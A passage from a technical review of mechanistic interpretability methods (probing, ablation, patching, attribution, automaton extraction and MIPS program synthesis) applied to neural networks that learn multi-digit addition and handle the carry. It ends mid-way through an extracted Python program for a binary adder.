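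| 1 | 3, with 9 and 4 set aside | 7 + 1 = 8 |
| All brackets closed | 8 | 8 |

The running-total strategy adds the 2 because two minus signs apply to it. This strategy requires storing one sign for each open bracket, while the other strategy requires storing a number as well. Some expressions don't distinguish the two strategies. For example, both give 9, 5 and 7 for ((9 − 4) + 2).

Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict each strategy's intermediate values from the hidden states. The probes predicted the running total more accurately than the inner subtotals, so they concluded that the networks use something close to the running-total strategy. That strategy would also explain why the networks could evaluate longer expressions than those in training, with accuracy that declined somewhat as the length grew.

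The poor decoding of subtotals is stronger evidence against the inner-brackets strategy than the successful decoding of the running total. A network that finishes inner brackets first must keep the subtotal, but one that uses a running total doesn't have to. Under either strategy, the hidden state after the 1 in the example must determine the running total if the network answers correctly, because that total is the answer when only closing brackets follow. The evidence from subtotals assumes that the probe would detect them if the network encoded them.

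Probes can also distinguish only between procedures that someone has already thought of. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) separate methods that look for a human concept in a network, as probing does, from methods that take the network apart and then ask what each part does. If the network had evaluated brackets in a third way, with different intermediate values, the probes would have missed it unless it resembled one of the two candidates.

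### From presence to use

Recurrent networks store information that their task doesn't require. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained bidirectional LSTMs to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted a *c*, which had no bearing on the answer, at a random place in half the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. The effect weakened as they reduced the hidden state from 600 units to 10, though accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. A very small adder may therefore have less irrelevant information for a probe to find.

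The same thing happened with real sentences. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense pairs so that tense could not help with the task. A probe recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Most of this information came from word vectors trained beforehand on other text. With vectors learned from scratch, both accuracies fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

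Ablation tests use by removing something and measuring what happens to the output. One can set a unit to zero or, as *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) does with whole states, replace it with its average over the dataset. In networks that add modulo a number, researchers ablate single frequencies. To ablate only the direction $w$ that a probe has found, scaled to length 1, one computes

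$$h' = h - \big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big)\, w$$

where $\mu$ is the average state. States with and without a carry then have the same value along $w$. If the adder depends on that direction and treats the average value as "no carry", it should lose every carry that the normal network would have passed on, so its wrong answers should all be too low.

If a network makes errors after a property is removed from its hidden state, that is weak evidence that it uses the property, because removing almost anything can cause errors. Amnesic probing (Elazar and colleagues, 2021) therefore compares the damage from removing a property with the damage from removing the same number of random directions. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes this control. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's performance on a property does not correlate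 with the property's importance to the task.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result for a recurrent network that solves Sudoku, mazes and visual puzzles. Linear probes recovered features of the solution with about 90% accuracy at the final step. Yet ablating the probes' directions had about as much effect as ablating random ones, while replacing whole states had a strong effect. The network therefore relied on its hidden states, but not especially on the directions the probes found.

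Sometimes a probe's direction does affect the network's output. Giulianelli and colleagues paused their LSTM just after the subject of each sentence and shifted its hidden state and memory cell slightly, in the direction that moved the probe's prediction towards the correct grammatical number (singular or plural). The LSTM then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. It chose the correct verb form in 85.4% of ordinary sentences, up from 78.1%, and in 75.6% of nonsense sentences with the same grammar, up from 70.7%. This improvement is more convincing than a drop in accuracy would be, since a random disturbance is unlikely to correct mistakes.

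### Copying a carry from one sum into another

Patching replaces an activation in one run of a network with the corresponding activation from another run. For example, a digit-serial adder computing 42 + 13 first adds 2 + 3 in the ones column, which gives 5 with no carry. In a separate run, the same network has just added 8 + 6, which produces a carry of 1. After the network writes the 5, we copy the hidden state from the 8 + 6 run into the 42 + 13 run. The next column is 4 + 1, so the network should write 6 instead of 5, making the full answer 65 instead of 55.

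Any correct adder would pass this test, whatever its algorithm. To test a particular direction $w$, one copies only the part of the state that lies along it:

$$h' = h_{\text{target}} + \big(w \cdot (h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})\big)\, w$$

If the next digit is 6 again, changing this one component was enough to introduce a carry. If it is still 5, the probe may have found a by-product that the next step doesn't use, or only one of several copies of the carry. Any other digit suggests the edit disturbed something besides the carry.

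The states after 8 + 6 and 2 + 3 differ in the written digit (4 and 5) as well as the carry, so a better source is 8 + 7, which also writes 5. A source without a carry, such as 1 + 4, serves as a control because copying from it should leave the next digit at 5. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires comparisons of this kind for edits to recurrent models, with an edit that should do nothing, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target. It also requires that the edit produce the intended sequence of later states, not merely a different immediate output. One can test this in an adder by making the next column 4 + 5. The copied carry should change its 9 to a 0 and raise the following digit by one.

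*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) uses both copying and removal to test a recurrent network that learns to navigate. When the network started from a state it had reached after settling on a solution, it typically settled in about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomising the dimensions that a correlation analysis had identified brought the time back to about 250 steps, while the other dimensions did not matter.

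Copying part of one hidden state into another may produce a state that the network never reaches in normal use, a problem that copying the whole state avoids. The network's output from such a state may be poor evidence of how it adds. One can check whether the edited state is close to states recorded during ordinary sums.

### Quantities a Transformer contains but does not pass on

The carry patching in a multiplication Transformer, described earlier, began with a quantity that the experimenters expected the model to use. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, examined a Transformer in which probes made a plausible algorithm look correct and patching gave a different picture. The model received a number $N$, a base $B$ and a position $D$, and had to output the digit at that position when $N$ is written in base $B$:

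$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For $N = 255$ and $B = 16$, the answer is 15 at positions 0 and 1, and 0 at position 2. Three ten-layer models, trained on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30, averaged 99.83% correct on number-base pairs that were not in the training data.

The formula suggests an algorithm that computes the power, divides, rounds down, and takes the remainder. Linear probes recovered the result of every step.

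| Quantity | Best $R^2$ from the model's activations | $R^2$ from $N$, $B$ and $D$ alone |
|---|---|---|
| $B^D$ | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $N/B^D$ | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| $N/B^D$ rounded down | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The probes beat the baseline from the raw inputs, and the stages seemed to appear in the right order, with the power clearest at the start and the answer clearest near the last layer. But Darade and Thorat also probed the same models before training and found that the intermediate quantities were already substantially decodable, in some cases nearly as well as after training. Random weights can mix the inputs into many combinations, from which a linear probe can reconstruct such quantities.

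A Transformer has a separate vector for each position in its input, and attention moves information between positions. The probes had decoded the power and both quotients most clearly at the position of the digit $D$, so Darade and Thorat tested how much the output relied on information from that position. When they blocked attention from the output positions to $D$ in all ten layers, accuracy fell to 32.06%. Blocking it only in layers 0 and 1 reduced accuracy to 73.08%, while blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%. The output therefore depended mostly on information received in the early layers, although the quotients were most decodable at layer 2.

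Patching then showed that the connection carried only which digit to report. For each problem, Darade and Thorat took three source problems, which differed from it only in $N$, only in $B$ or only in $D$, and replaced what the output positions received from the position of $D$ with what they received in the source problem. Sources with a different $N$ or $B$ never changed an answer, but with a different $D$ the model gave the source problem's answer 99.84% of the time. If the connection had carried a quotient, changing $N$ or $B$ should have altered the answer as well.

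A further search found that $N$, $B$ and $D$ reach the output mostly by separate routes. Models with only about a fifth of the candidate connections still answered 93.40% of problems correctly. This rules out a staged calculation that passes a quotient from the position of $D$ to the output. Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so they do not claim that the model never computes the formula. A recurrent network has no separate positions to disconnect after it has read its input, so the corresponding experiment would patch different directions within one hidden state.

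### Testing the methods on networks with known algorithms

When a method gives a surprising result for a trained network, one usually can't tell whether the network or the method is responsible. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (Hao, 2020) avoids this problem by setting the weights of four LSTMs by hand, so that each solves its task perfectly by a known algorithm. It then tests five attribution methods on them, which give each input symbol a score for its influence on the output.

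Occlusion replaces a symbol's code with zeros and records how the output changes. Saliency uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with the input. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the input, and integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from zero to the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the output score backwards through the network.

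Two of the LSTMs used different strategies to decide whether a string contained *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, possibly with other letters in between. One counted symbols and matching pairs. The other simulated a finite automaton, with one hidden unit for each combination of a state and the latest symbol. An adder built this way would need 200 units, for two carries and a hundred digit pairs. Hao repeatedly removed the symbol with the highest score until none of the four patterns remained, and recorded how much of the string he had removed, which should be little if the scoring method is good.

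| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible order | 42.7% | 42.7% |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible score on the counting network and did no better than chance on the automaton, even though the two networks classify every string alike. Occlusion did better on the automaton, but its scores still didn't match the symbols that mattered. Replacing a symbol with zeros reset the automaton to its starting state, so occlusion measured whether the remaining symbols would have led to the same answer on their own.

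Hao reports in his abstract that all five methods fail to produce the expected explanations, but in his detailed results, gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched his expectations on a simpler task, deciding whether a string contained more *a*s than *b*s. All five failed on the automaton network. In some cases, whether a method fails also depends on what Hao expected. For example, occlusion gives each *a* in *aacb* a score of zero, because removing one leaves the other to form *ab*. Those scores correctly describe the effect of removing a single symbol, but Hao expected both *a*s to count.

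The failures on the automaton matter most for addition, because column addition is itself an automaton. A carry is either 0 or 1. In 8 + 6, a very small change to the code for 6 leaves the carry at 1, so the gradient can be close to zero even though replacing the 6 with a 1 would remove the carry. The more firmly a network separates its two carry states, the less a gradient reveals about the digits that set them. Replacing whole digits avoids this problem. It also avoids the unnatural all-zero input that reset Hao's automaton, because the network has processed every replacement digit in training.

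Hao's approach of building weights by hand can also be used to check probes and patching, though he tested neither. One can build an adder that stores only a carry and another that stores the last digit sum other than 9, then check whether a proposed probe or patch distinguishes them before using it on a trained network. However, Hao's weights push the gates much closer to 0 and 1 than training may.

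## How trained networks handle the carry in addition

Weights set by hand can make every unit in a network act as a switch, but training doesn't guarantee this, because a tanh unit can take any value between −1 and 1 and still contribute to correct answers. Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained their addition networks with noise, which drove the active units to the ends of that range. In one of these networks, they found a single unit that appears to hold the carry.

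### Noise that turns units into switches

Their update rule adds one term to that of the Elman network:

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + h_{t-1} \odot X_\nu + b)$$

Here $X_\nu$ is a vector of random numbers drawn afresh at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0, and $\nu$ sets their spread. Most of the experiments use $\nu = 1$. The noise is added before the tanh function, so its effect depends on how steep tanh is at that point. If a unit's input is 0, noise of +1 or −1 moves its output to 0.76 or −0.76. If the input is 5, the same noise leaves the output between 0.999 and 1. The network is therefore reliable only if the units it depends on receive strongly positive or negative inputs, and training adjusts the weights to produce such inputs.

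Oliva and Lago-Fernández also used L1 regularisation, which penalises each weight in proportion to its absolute size and so shrinks weights that contribute little. This penalty pulls the units' activations towards 0, where noise disturbs them most. To avoid this conflict, they multiplied the noise by the unit's previous activation. A unit near 0 then receives almost no noise and can stay there, while a unit near −1 or 1 receives all of it. After training, each unit either stayed near 0 or switched between values near −1 and 1. In a network trained without noise, a typical unit took values across the whole range.

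### The unit that feeds back

All the networks reached 100% accuracy on their training and validation data. For addition, the published results show one network that works in base 4, where the digits run from 0 to 3. Six of its 20 units (1, 5, 6, 7, 11 and 14) were active, and the rest stayed close to 0.

Information passes from one step to the next through the weights from the hidden state back to itself. Of the six active units, only unit 14 had non-negligible weights leading to the next step. The other five help determine only the digit written at the current step. Oliva and Lago-Fernández conclude that unit 14 presumably codes the carry, since the carry is all that addition has to keep from one column to the next.

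Everything the network retains from earlier columns passes through unit 14, which has only two values. Correct addition requires distinguishing a carry of 0 from a carry of 1, so if the network adds correctly, each value must stand for one of the carries. This rules out the adder described earlier that stores its last digit sum other than 9. In base 4, that adder would store the last digit sum other than 3, which can be 0, 1, 2, 4, 5 or 6, too many possibilities for a two-valued unit to distinguish. The argument assumes that the small remaining weights are negligible. One could check this by flipping unit 14 between two columns and seeing whether the next digit changes by one, but the study doesn't include that intervention.

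A single tanh unit can both store the carry and update it. Suppose that it is at 1 after a carry and at −1 otherwise, and that it receives the digits $a_t$ and $b_t$ as numbers:

$$h_t = \tanh\big(10\,(a_t + b_t + \tfrac{1}{2}h_{t-1} - 3)\big)$$

Without an incoming carry, the inner bracket is $a_t + b_t - 3.5$, which is positive when the digits sum to 4 or more. With an incoming carry, it is $a_t + b_t - 2.5$, which is positive when they sum to 3 or more. These are exactly the cases in which a base 4 column produces a carry. The bracket is always at least 0.5 away from 0, so the input to tanh is at least 5 in absolute value, where noise has little effect on the output. The trained weights may well differ from these, but the example shows why one unit could be enough.

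### Fourteen clusters for eight states

Six two-valued units can form 64 combinations, and the base 4 network used 14 of them. (The carry unit is also numbered 14, by coincidence.) Each of these 14 combinations appears as a very tight cluster of hidden states.

Column addition in base 4 needs eight states, one for each combination of written digit and next carry, compared with the four that Michaud and colleagues found in binary. The separator between sums adds no states, because when it arrives the network writes the last carry and resets the carry to 0, which leaves it in the same state as after a column total of 0 or 1.

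So at least six of the 14 clusters are redundant, possibly because the network keeps the digit sum and the incoming carry separate. Two base 4 digits can sum to anything from 0 to 6, and each of these seven sums can occur with or without an incoming carry, which makes 14 cases if the separator counts as 0 + 0. If this explanation is right, 1 + 2 without a carry and 1 + 1 with one would lead to different clusters, although both give a total of 3. The match between 14 cases and 14 clusters may be a coincidence, and comparing the hidden states after those two columns would show whether it is. Either way, the extra distinctions cannot affect later columns if only unit 14 feeds back.

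The network has eight states, although the carry has only two values, because of its architecture. *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) explains that a simple recurrent network reduces to a Moore machine, an automaton whose output depends on its state alone. A Mealy machine, such as the two-state adder described earlier, does not need to encode the digit it is about to write in its state. The paper's dual network reduces to a Mealy machine, which generally has fewer states, and the paper tests it on addition in several bases. Counting clusters therefore reveals little about a network's procedure unless one also considers how the network produces its output.

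### Whether the clusters stay put

A cluster can serve as an automaton state only if the network's hidden state keeps returning to such clusters. If small deviations grew at each step, the hidden state would drift away from the clusters on long inputs, and the automaton would no longer describe the network. Oliva and Lago-Fernández tested for this in several ways but did not show every result for addition.

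| Test | Regular languages | Base 4 addition |
|---|---|---|
| Each cluster and input lead to one cluster | Shown for Tomita 3 | Shown |
| Accuracy on strings of a million symbols, compared with an LSTM | Shown for Tomita 3 and BxA | Not shown |
| Return to the clusters after a random push | Shown for Tomita 3 | Shown |

A regular language is a set of strings that a finite automaton can recognise. BxA contains the strings that start with *b* and end with *a*, so a network has to remember the first symbol however long the string is. Tomita 3 excludes strings in which an odd run of *b*s follows an odd run of *a*s. For each problem, Oliva and Lago-Fernández trained 20 networks on strings of at most 100 symbols, then tested them on 100 strings of a million symbols. On both languages, the noise-trained networks stayed at 100% accuracy to the end. A standard LSTM began to fail after about 300,000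 symbols on Tomita 3 and much earlier on BxA.

A random sum with a million columns would be a weaker test of memory than BxA. Three quarters of random base 4 digit pairs set the carry regardless of its previous value, and only pairs that sum to 3 pass it on. The longest run of such pairs in a million columns would typically be about ten. Making an adder hold a carry for a million steps would require a specially constructed sum, such as 1 added to a number made up entirely of 3s.

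To perturb the network, Oliva and Lago-Fernández started it in one of its clusters, added Gaussian noise to the hidden state and gave it five inputs. They used noise levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and averaged over all starting clusters and all five-input strings. For base 4 addition, as for Tomita 3, the average distance from the expected cluster centre fell almost to zero within a few steps.

The one-unit formula shows how this can happen. Suppose that noise pushes the carry unit from 1 down to 0.8, and that the next two digits sum to 3, so the result depends entirely on the stored carry. The input to tanh falls from 5 to 4, and the new activation is 0.9993. The error has shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0007 in one step. (A negative Lyapunov exponent describes this kind of shrinking as an average rate.)

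Stability and fixed transitions together are better evidence that a network can add long numbers than any random test could be. If each input always takes the network from a given cluster to the same next cluster, and deviations shrink at each step, then a network that handles each transition correctly will add numbers of any length. The base 4 adder has 14 clusters and 17 inputs (the sixteen digit pairs and the separator), which makes 238 transitions. The published diagrams show five of the inputs for each cluster, and Oliva and Lago-Fernández report that the transitions are deterministic in general. Recovery from small pushes does not show which unit holds the carry, because a push to a unit that feeds nothing back into the network would also disappear.

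### A carry in a network trained without noise

*Learning Simple Arithmetic Procedures* (Cottrell and Tsung, 1989) examined an Elman network trained without the noise and regularisation that favour these tidy clusters. The network had 16 hidden units and also worked in base 4, but it performed addition as a sequence of actions. At each step it received the two digits of the current column and chose one of four actions: write a digit, announce a carry, move to the next column, or stop. For a column that produced a carry, the correct sequence was write, carry, next. The network then received the next two digits, with no mark to show that a carry was due, and had to write one more than their sum.

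Even this task was difficult to learn. There are 4,096 sums with up to three digits in each number, and a network trained on a random 1% of them did poorly on the rest. Training on 8% from the start did not converge in 5,000 passes through the data. Cottrell and Tsung succeeded by starting with 1% and repeatedly doubling the training set, up to 8%. The resulting network generalised well to the remaining short sums but got 10 of 100 longer ones wrong. After brief extra training on some longer sums, its error rate on new ones fell below 1%.

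To see how the network stored a carry, Cottrell and Tsung recorded its hidden states during ten sums and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states vary most. They then plotted a 30-step sum, which had at least ten columns. Along the direction of greatest variation, every "next" state was positive if it followed a carry and negative if it followed a written digit. The two situations call for the same action but require different digits one step later, so this separation is the network's memory of the carry.

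Any network that did this task correctly would have to distinguish the two situations. The analysis also showed that they differed along the direction in which the hidden states varied most. But this network had more help than the noise-trained adder, which learned from digits alone. Cottrell and Tsung supplied "carry" as a correct answer during training, so the network did not have to discover the concept. They also did not test whether altering a hidden state changed the next digit.

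The direction of second-greatest variation roughly tracked the number of steps since the sum began, which column addition doesn't require. This may be related to the errors on longer sums. If hidden states shift with elapsed time, a ten-column sum produces states that never occurred in three-column sums, so the network was never trained to respond to them.

Another experiment in the same study compared the Elman network with a Jordan network, whose memory is a fading average of its own past outputs. Both learned the original task, which the Jordan network could do because the word "carry" was among its outputs. Cottrell and Tsung then changed the order to write, next, carry, so the network had to output a carry after the digits that caused it were no longer in the input. In base 4, 1 + 1 and 3 + 3 both end in the digit 2, but only 3 + 3 produces a carry. The Jordan network's memory contains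 the same 2 in both cases, and it memorised its training sums without learning the rule. The Elman network, whose hidden state could retain information about the digits that was not in the output, learned the rule in about twice the usual time.

### A carry on a stack

The stack-augmented network described earlier also put the carry somewhere an observer could read it directly. Joulin and Mikolov, in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, gave it 100 hidden units and ten stacks. A true stack either adds an item or removes one, and gradient descent can't adjust a choice of that kind by small amounts. Their network blends the two actions instead. The value on top of a stack becomes

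$$s_t[0] = p_{\text{push}}\,\sigma(D h_t) + p_{\text{pop}}\,s_{t-1}[1]$$

where $p_{\text{push}}$ and $p_{\text{pop}}$ are probabilities that the network computes from its hidden state, $\sigma(D h_t)$ is the new value and $s_{t-1}[1]$ is the value that was second from the top. A third action, in an extended version of the rule, leaves the stack unchanged. When the probabilities are not quite 0 or 1, each step mixes in a little of the wrong value, and the errors build up over long sequences. Rounding the stack controls after training partly solves this.

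In the trained copy that Joulin and Mikolov examined, stack 5 indicated the carry while the network wrote the answer. Earlier, while the network read the first number, stacks 3 and 5 captured that number's digits, which the network then copied to stack 6. A probe trained on stack 5 during the reading phase would have detected digits and no carry. The network also used stack 1 to track whether it was reading the first number, reading the second or writing the result.

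In their experiments on simple algorithms, Joulin and Mikolov removed the usual connection from one hidden state to the next, so the network had to keep anything it needed later, including the carry, on a stack. The two values of stack 5 are good evidence that the network formed a discrete carry, but an ordinary recurrent network might not store it so neatly. The roles of the stacks are also an interpretation of recorded values. Overwriting the top of stack 5 halfway through an answer would test whether the next digit depends on it.

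Training used pairs of numbers with fewer than 20 digits in total, and the tests used pairs with up to 60. On average the networks generalised to the longer numbers, but some runs overfitted, so accuracy varied more between runs than on the simpler tasks. The account of the stacks comes from a run that generalised. It would be useful to know whether the failed runs lacked a two-valued carry or stored the digits badly.

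### Adding without passing a carry from column to column

All the networks above produce the lowest digit first, so they can compute the carry into each column before they reach it. A network that receives every digit at once can use other methods. *Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* examines a feedforward network with 422 parameters that adds two 8-bit numbers and drops any overflow beyond the eighth bit. Its first-layer weights roughly double from each bit to the next and are mostly the same for both numbers. The first layer therefore turns the bits into magnitudes and adds them in one step, rather than imitating the logic gates of an electronic adder.

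The network then has to convert the total back into bits. Darade and Thorat set their Transformer the same task, except that here the base is always 2. As the total increases from 0, the bit worth $2^k$ starts at 0 and flips every $2^k$ values. The first-layer units respond to the total in waves of different lengths, and later layers combine these waves and flatten them towards −1 and 1. For 3 + 1, the total is 4, so the bits worth 1 and 2 are off and the bit worth 4 is on. The network gets this result without moving any quantity between columns, whereas binary column addition carries a 1 twice.

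This solution came partly from the network's design. The first layer used a custom activation function shaped like one period of a flattened sine wave, and a plain sine worked in much the same way. A network with only tanh units might not have found this method. The method also does not extend to arbitrarily long numbers. To set the bit worth 128 correctly, the network must distinguish totals of 127 and 128 on a scale that runs to 510, and the scale doubles with each extra bit.

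Transformers that write the highest digit first have to work out carries in advance. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 small models, most with two or three layers. Their paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024), describes a method that fits the accurate ones. The method assigns each column one of three values: 1 if its digits sum to at least 10, 0 if they sum to at most 8, and U, for uncertain, if they sum to 9. It keeps each 0 or 1 and replaces each U with the result from the columns to its right. In 555 + 448, the values from left to right are U, U and 1. Both U's become 1, so the leftmost column carries and the answer, 1003, begins with 1.

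A recurrent network that reads the lowest digits first never needs U, because it already has the incoming carry. In the Transformers' method, U lets the model combine columns in any grouping, so it does not have to start at the right. For example, it could combine the two left-hand columns of 555 + 448 into a single U before processing the ones column.

Quirke and colleagues trained models on extra examples of long carry chains, and 29 of the models made fewer than ten errors on a million test questions. An automated search found the required parts in all 27 accurate models that could add. When they kept 48 of the 152 components in one five-digit model and replaced the others with their average values, the model retained 94% of its original accuracy. With 48 random components, accuracy fell to zero. They also used patching to test the long carry in four models. Changing only the column that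 decided the carry altered exactly the answer digit that should change, while control patches that left the carry the same did not alter that digit.

Those tests also showed that the models do not follow the method exactly. The method resolves every U by the time the model reaches the equals sign, but in the models the resolved carry appeared later, as the model was about to write the digits that depended on it. The delay was longer in the eight-digit models than in those with five or six digits. No single component was necessary, because several carried the same information. Quirke and colleagues also did not find a component that selects the column deciding the carry.

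A large language model may estimate the carry rather than compute it exactly. *The Shape of Addition* studies how the 36-layer model Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers. The paper defines a "carry potential" $\Phi$, the total of all lower columns measured in units of the current column. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the ones digits to 11, so at the hundreds column $\Phi = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51$. The true carry is the whole part, 1. A model that rounded down a noisy estimate of $\Phi$ would make most of its errors when $\Phi$ was close to a whole number. Qwen3-4B's errors followed this pattern, which fitted noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05.

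The model's activations suggest that the carry is its main source of error. Probes on the final layer decoded the column sum and the carry potential separately, and combining them gave the correct digit 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

*The Shape of Addition* also reports that shifting an activation along the supposed carry direction changes the output digit, and that a smaller shift is enough when the activation is already near the boundary. This supports an analogue carry less than it seems to, because the direction came from the average final-layer states for the outputs 4 and 5. Moving along it should turn a 4 into a 5 however the model computed the carry.

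A model that looks only one column ahead, as Baeumel and colleagues proposed, would also make the errors near whole numbers, because the lower columns often decide the carry there. A sum in which the next column's digits total 10 and all lower digits are 0 would help distinguish the two explanations. A model that looks one column ahead would always get that carry right. But $\Phi$ is exactly 1 for this sum, so a model with a noisy estimate of $\Phi$ would fall below 1 about half the time and miss the carry.

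## Turning a trained network into a program or a proof

A noisy estimate of the carry and a one-column lookahead both predict many of a language model's errors, and deciding between them is hard without a complete description of the model. Researchers have produced such descriptions for some small recurrent networks by converting them into automata, short programs or equations that can be checked line by line, and in a few cases have proved that the result adds correctly.

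### Extracting an automaton

The oldest of these methods treats regions of hidden-state space as the states of an automaton. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual procedure. Researchers run the trained network on many sequences and record its hidden state after every symbol. They then divide the space into cells, either by cutting it into equal boxes or by clustering nearby hidden states. Each cell becomes a state of the automaton, and the recorded sequences show which cell follows which for each input symbol. Finally, they merge all automaton states that lead to the same outputs on every further input, which leaves the smallest automaton with that behaviour. For a binary adder, this should leave two states, one for each carry value.

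Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on five kinds of recurrent network, including Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs. They trained them on the seven Tomita grammars, sets of binary strings that automata with three to six states can recognise, and counted how often they recovered exactly the right automaton. Most networks did well on the simpler grammars and worse on the more complex ones. They defined a grammar as complex if it accepts about as many strings as it rejects and the accepted strings differ little from the rejected ones. Tomita 5, for example, requires an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, so changing any single symbol of an accepted string makes it unacceptable. Tomita 5 needs only four states, so even a small automaton can be difficult to recover. Several kinds of network failed on the most complex grammars. Second-order networks, whose update multiplies entries of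 the hidden state by entries of the input, were among the few that did well.

The procedure returns an automaton even if the network has no separate states, so one can object that the states come from the analyst's cells and not from the network. A network with a single unit shows the problem. Suppose that it reads a string of bits, starts from 0 and updates its hidden state by

$$h_t = \frac{h_{t-1} + x_t}{2}$$

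Reading a 1 puts the hidden state in the upper half of the interval from 0 to 1, and reading a 0 puts it in the lower half. Cutting the interval into halves gives a two-state automaton that remembers the last bit. Quarters give four states that remember the last two bits, and eighths give eight states that remember the last three. All of these automata have consistent transitions, and if the output changes gradually with $h_t$, the merging step doesn't reduce them to the same machine, so the number of states depends only on how finely we cut.

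The objection is much weaker when the hidden states form tight clusters with empty space between them, because any division into cells whose boundaries run through the gaps gives the same automaton. According to Wang and colleagues, the whole approach rests on the hypothesis that a well-trained network already keeps its hidden states in distinct regions, and earlier work confirmed this for second-order networks. The noise-trained base 4 adder, with its 14 tight clusters, also fits the hypothesis.

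Wang and colleagues mention another criticism, that training is so sensitive to a network's initial state that extraction may be unstable. They reply that in their earlier experiments, extraction from second-order networks stayed relatively stable even when the hidden layer started from random values. This addresses repeatability, but a repeatable result can still depend on the choice of cells, since anyone who divides the one-unit network's state space into quarters will find the same four states.

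Merging can also remove the information one is looking for. The decimal adder that stores the most recent digit sum other than 9 has 18 possible memories, but merging reduces them to the two carries, because memories that stand for the same carry always lead to the same digits. To find out what a network stores, one has to look at the automaton before merging. Methods that build an automaton from the network's answers alone can't distinguish this adder from one that stores the carry. They also become slow when there are many input symbols, and a decimal adder has a hundred, one for each pair of digits.

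### From hidden states to Python code

Michaud and colleagues automated the extraction and also converted the table of transitions into Python code. They call their method MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis.

MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do the task. Candidates differ in the number of hidden units and in the width and depth of each of the two feed-forward networks that compute the next hidden state ($f$) and the output ($g$). MIPS ranks the roughly 75 million candidates from simple to complex, counting depth more than width. It trains five copies of a candidate from different random weights and tests them on batches of 65,536 examples. If no copy gets a whole batch right, MIPS moves to more complex candidates in growing steps. Once a copy succeeds, MIPS searches back down the ranking for the simplest candidate that still works.

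The resulting network's weights usually look random, because many different sets of weights produce the same outputs. MIPS uses this freedom to rewrite the network in a standard form. It rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, then picks coordinates in which each hidden unit affects as few others as possible (the Jordan normal form of the update matrix). Two further transformations simplify the input weights and remove unnecessary constants. Finally, MIPS rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

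For example, one network outputs the sum of the last five numbers it has read. Without the rewriting, the program extracted from it has five variables with update formulas such as $-b + c + 190$. With the rewriting, each variable passes its value to the next, and the output is the sum of all five. The rewriting is less reliable for adders because their update can't be linear. When an update is nonlinear, MIPS chooses the new coordinates as if the nonlinear part were absent.

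The next task is to replace the continuous hidden states with whole numbers or bits. Suppose that a hidden unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, which are all multiples of 1.5. All four values therefore fit the formula

$$h = 1.5\,k + 0.2$$

with $k = 1, 2, 4$ and $5$. The value for $k = 3$ just didn't occur in the data. With several hidden units, the states may form a lattice, a regular grid that can be slanted and stretched. MIPS then looks for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ that give every hidden state as $h = Ak + b$, where $k$ is now a list of whole numbers.

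Trained networks are rarely this exact. If the third value were 6.3, the largest number that divides all the gaps would be 0.1, and the integers would become 0, 15, 46 and 60 instead of 0, 1, 3 and 4. MIPS therefore ignores remainders below a threshold. It tries a range of thresholds and keeps the lattice with the shortest description, where larger integers and larger deviations from the recorded states both make the description longer.

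The integers needn't match the quantities a programmer would choose. In the program that MIPS extracted for adding the last two numbers, one variable holds 99 minus the previous number:

$$a' = x - b + 99, \qquad b' = 99 - x$$

Here $x$ is the current number, $a'$ is the output and a prime marks a new value. After reading 5, the program has $b = 94$. If 3 comes next, the output is $3 - 94 + 99 = 8$, which is correct.

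After this step, a table of integers or bits describes the whole network, and MIPS looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the table. If a function is linear, MIPS fits the coefficients and rounds them. If a function maps bits to a bit, MIPS can always write out every combination of inputs that gives 1, and if the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula in terms of their sum. For everything else, it tries formulas one by one, up to six symbols long.

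### The binary adder

In the network that learned binary addition, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. MIPS gives each cluster a different two-bit label, trying all 24 possible labellings and keeping the one that gives the shortest program. This quickly becomes impractical for networks with more clusters, because eight clusters have 40,320 labellings and sixteen have about 21 trillion.

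With its variables renamed, the program for binary addition comes down to this:

```
digit, carry = 0, 0
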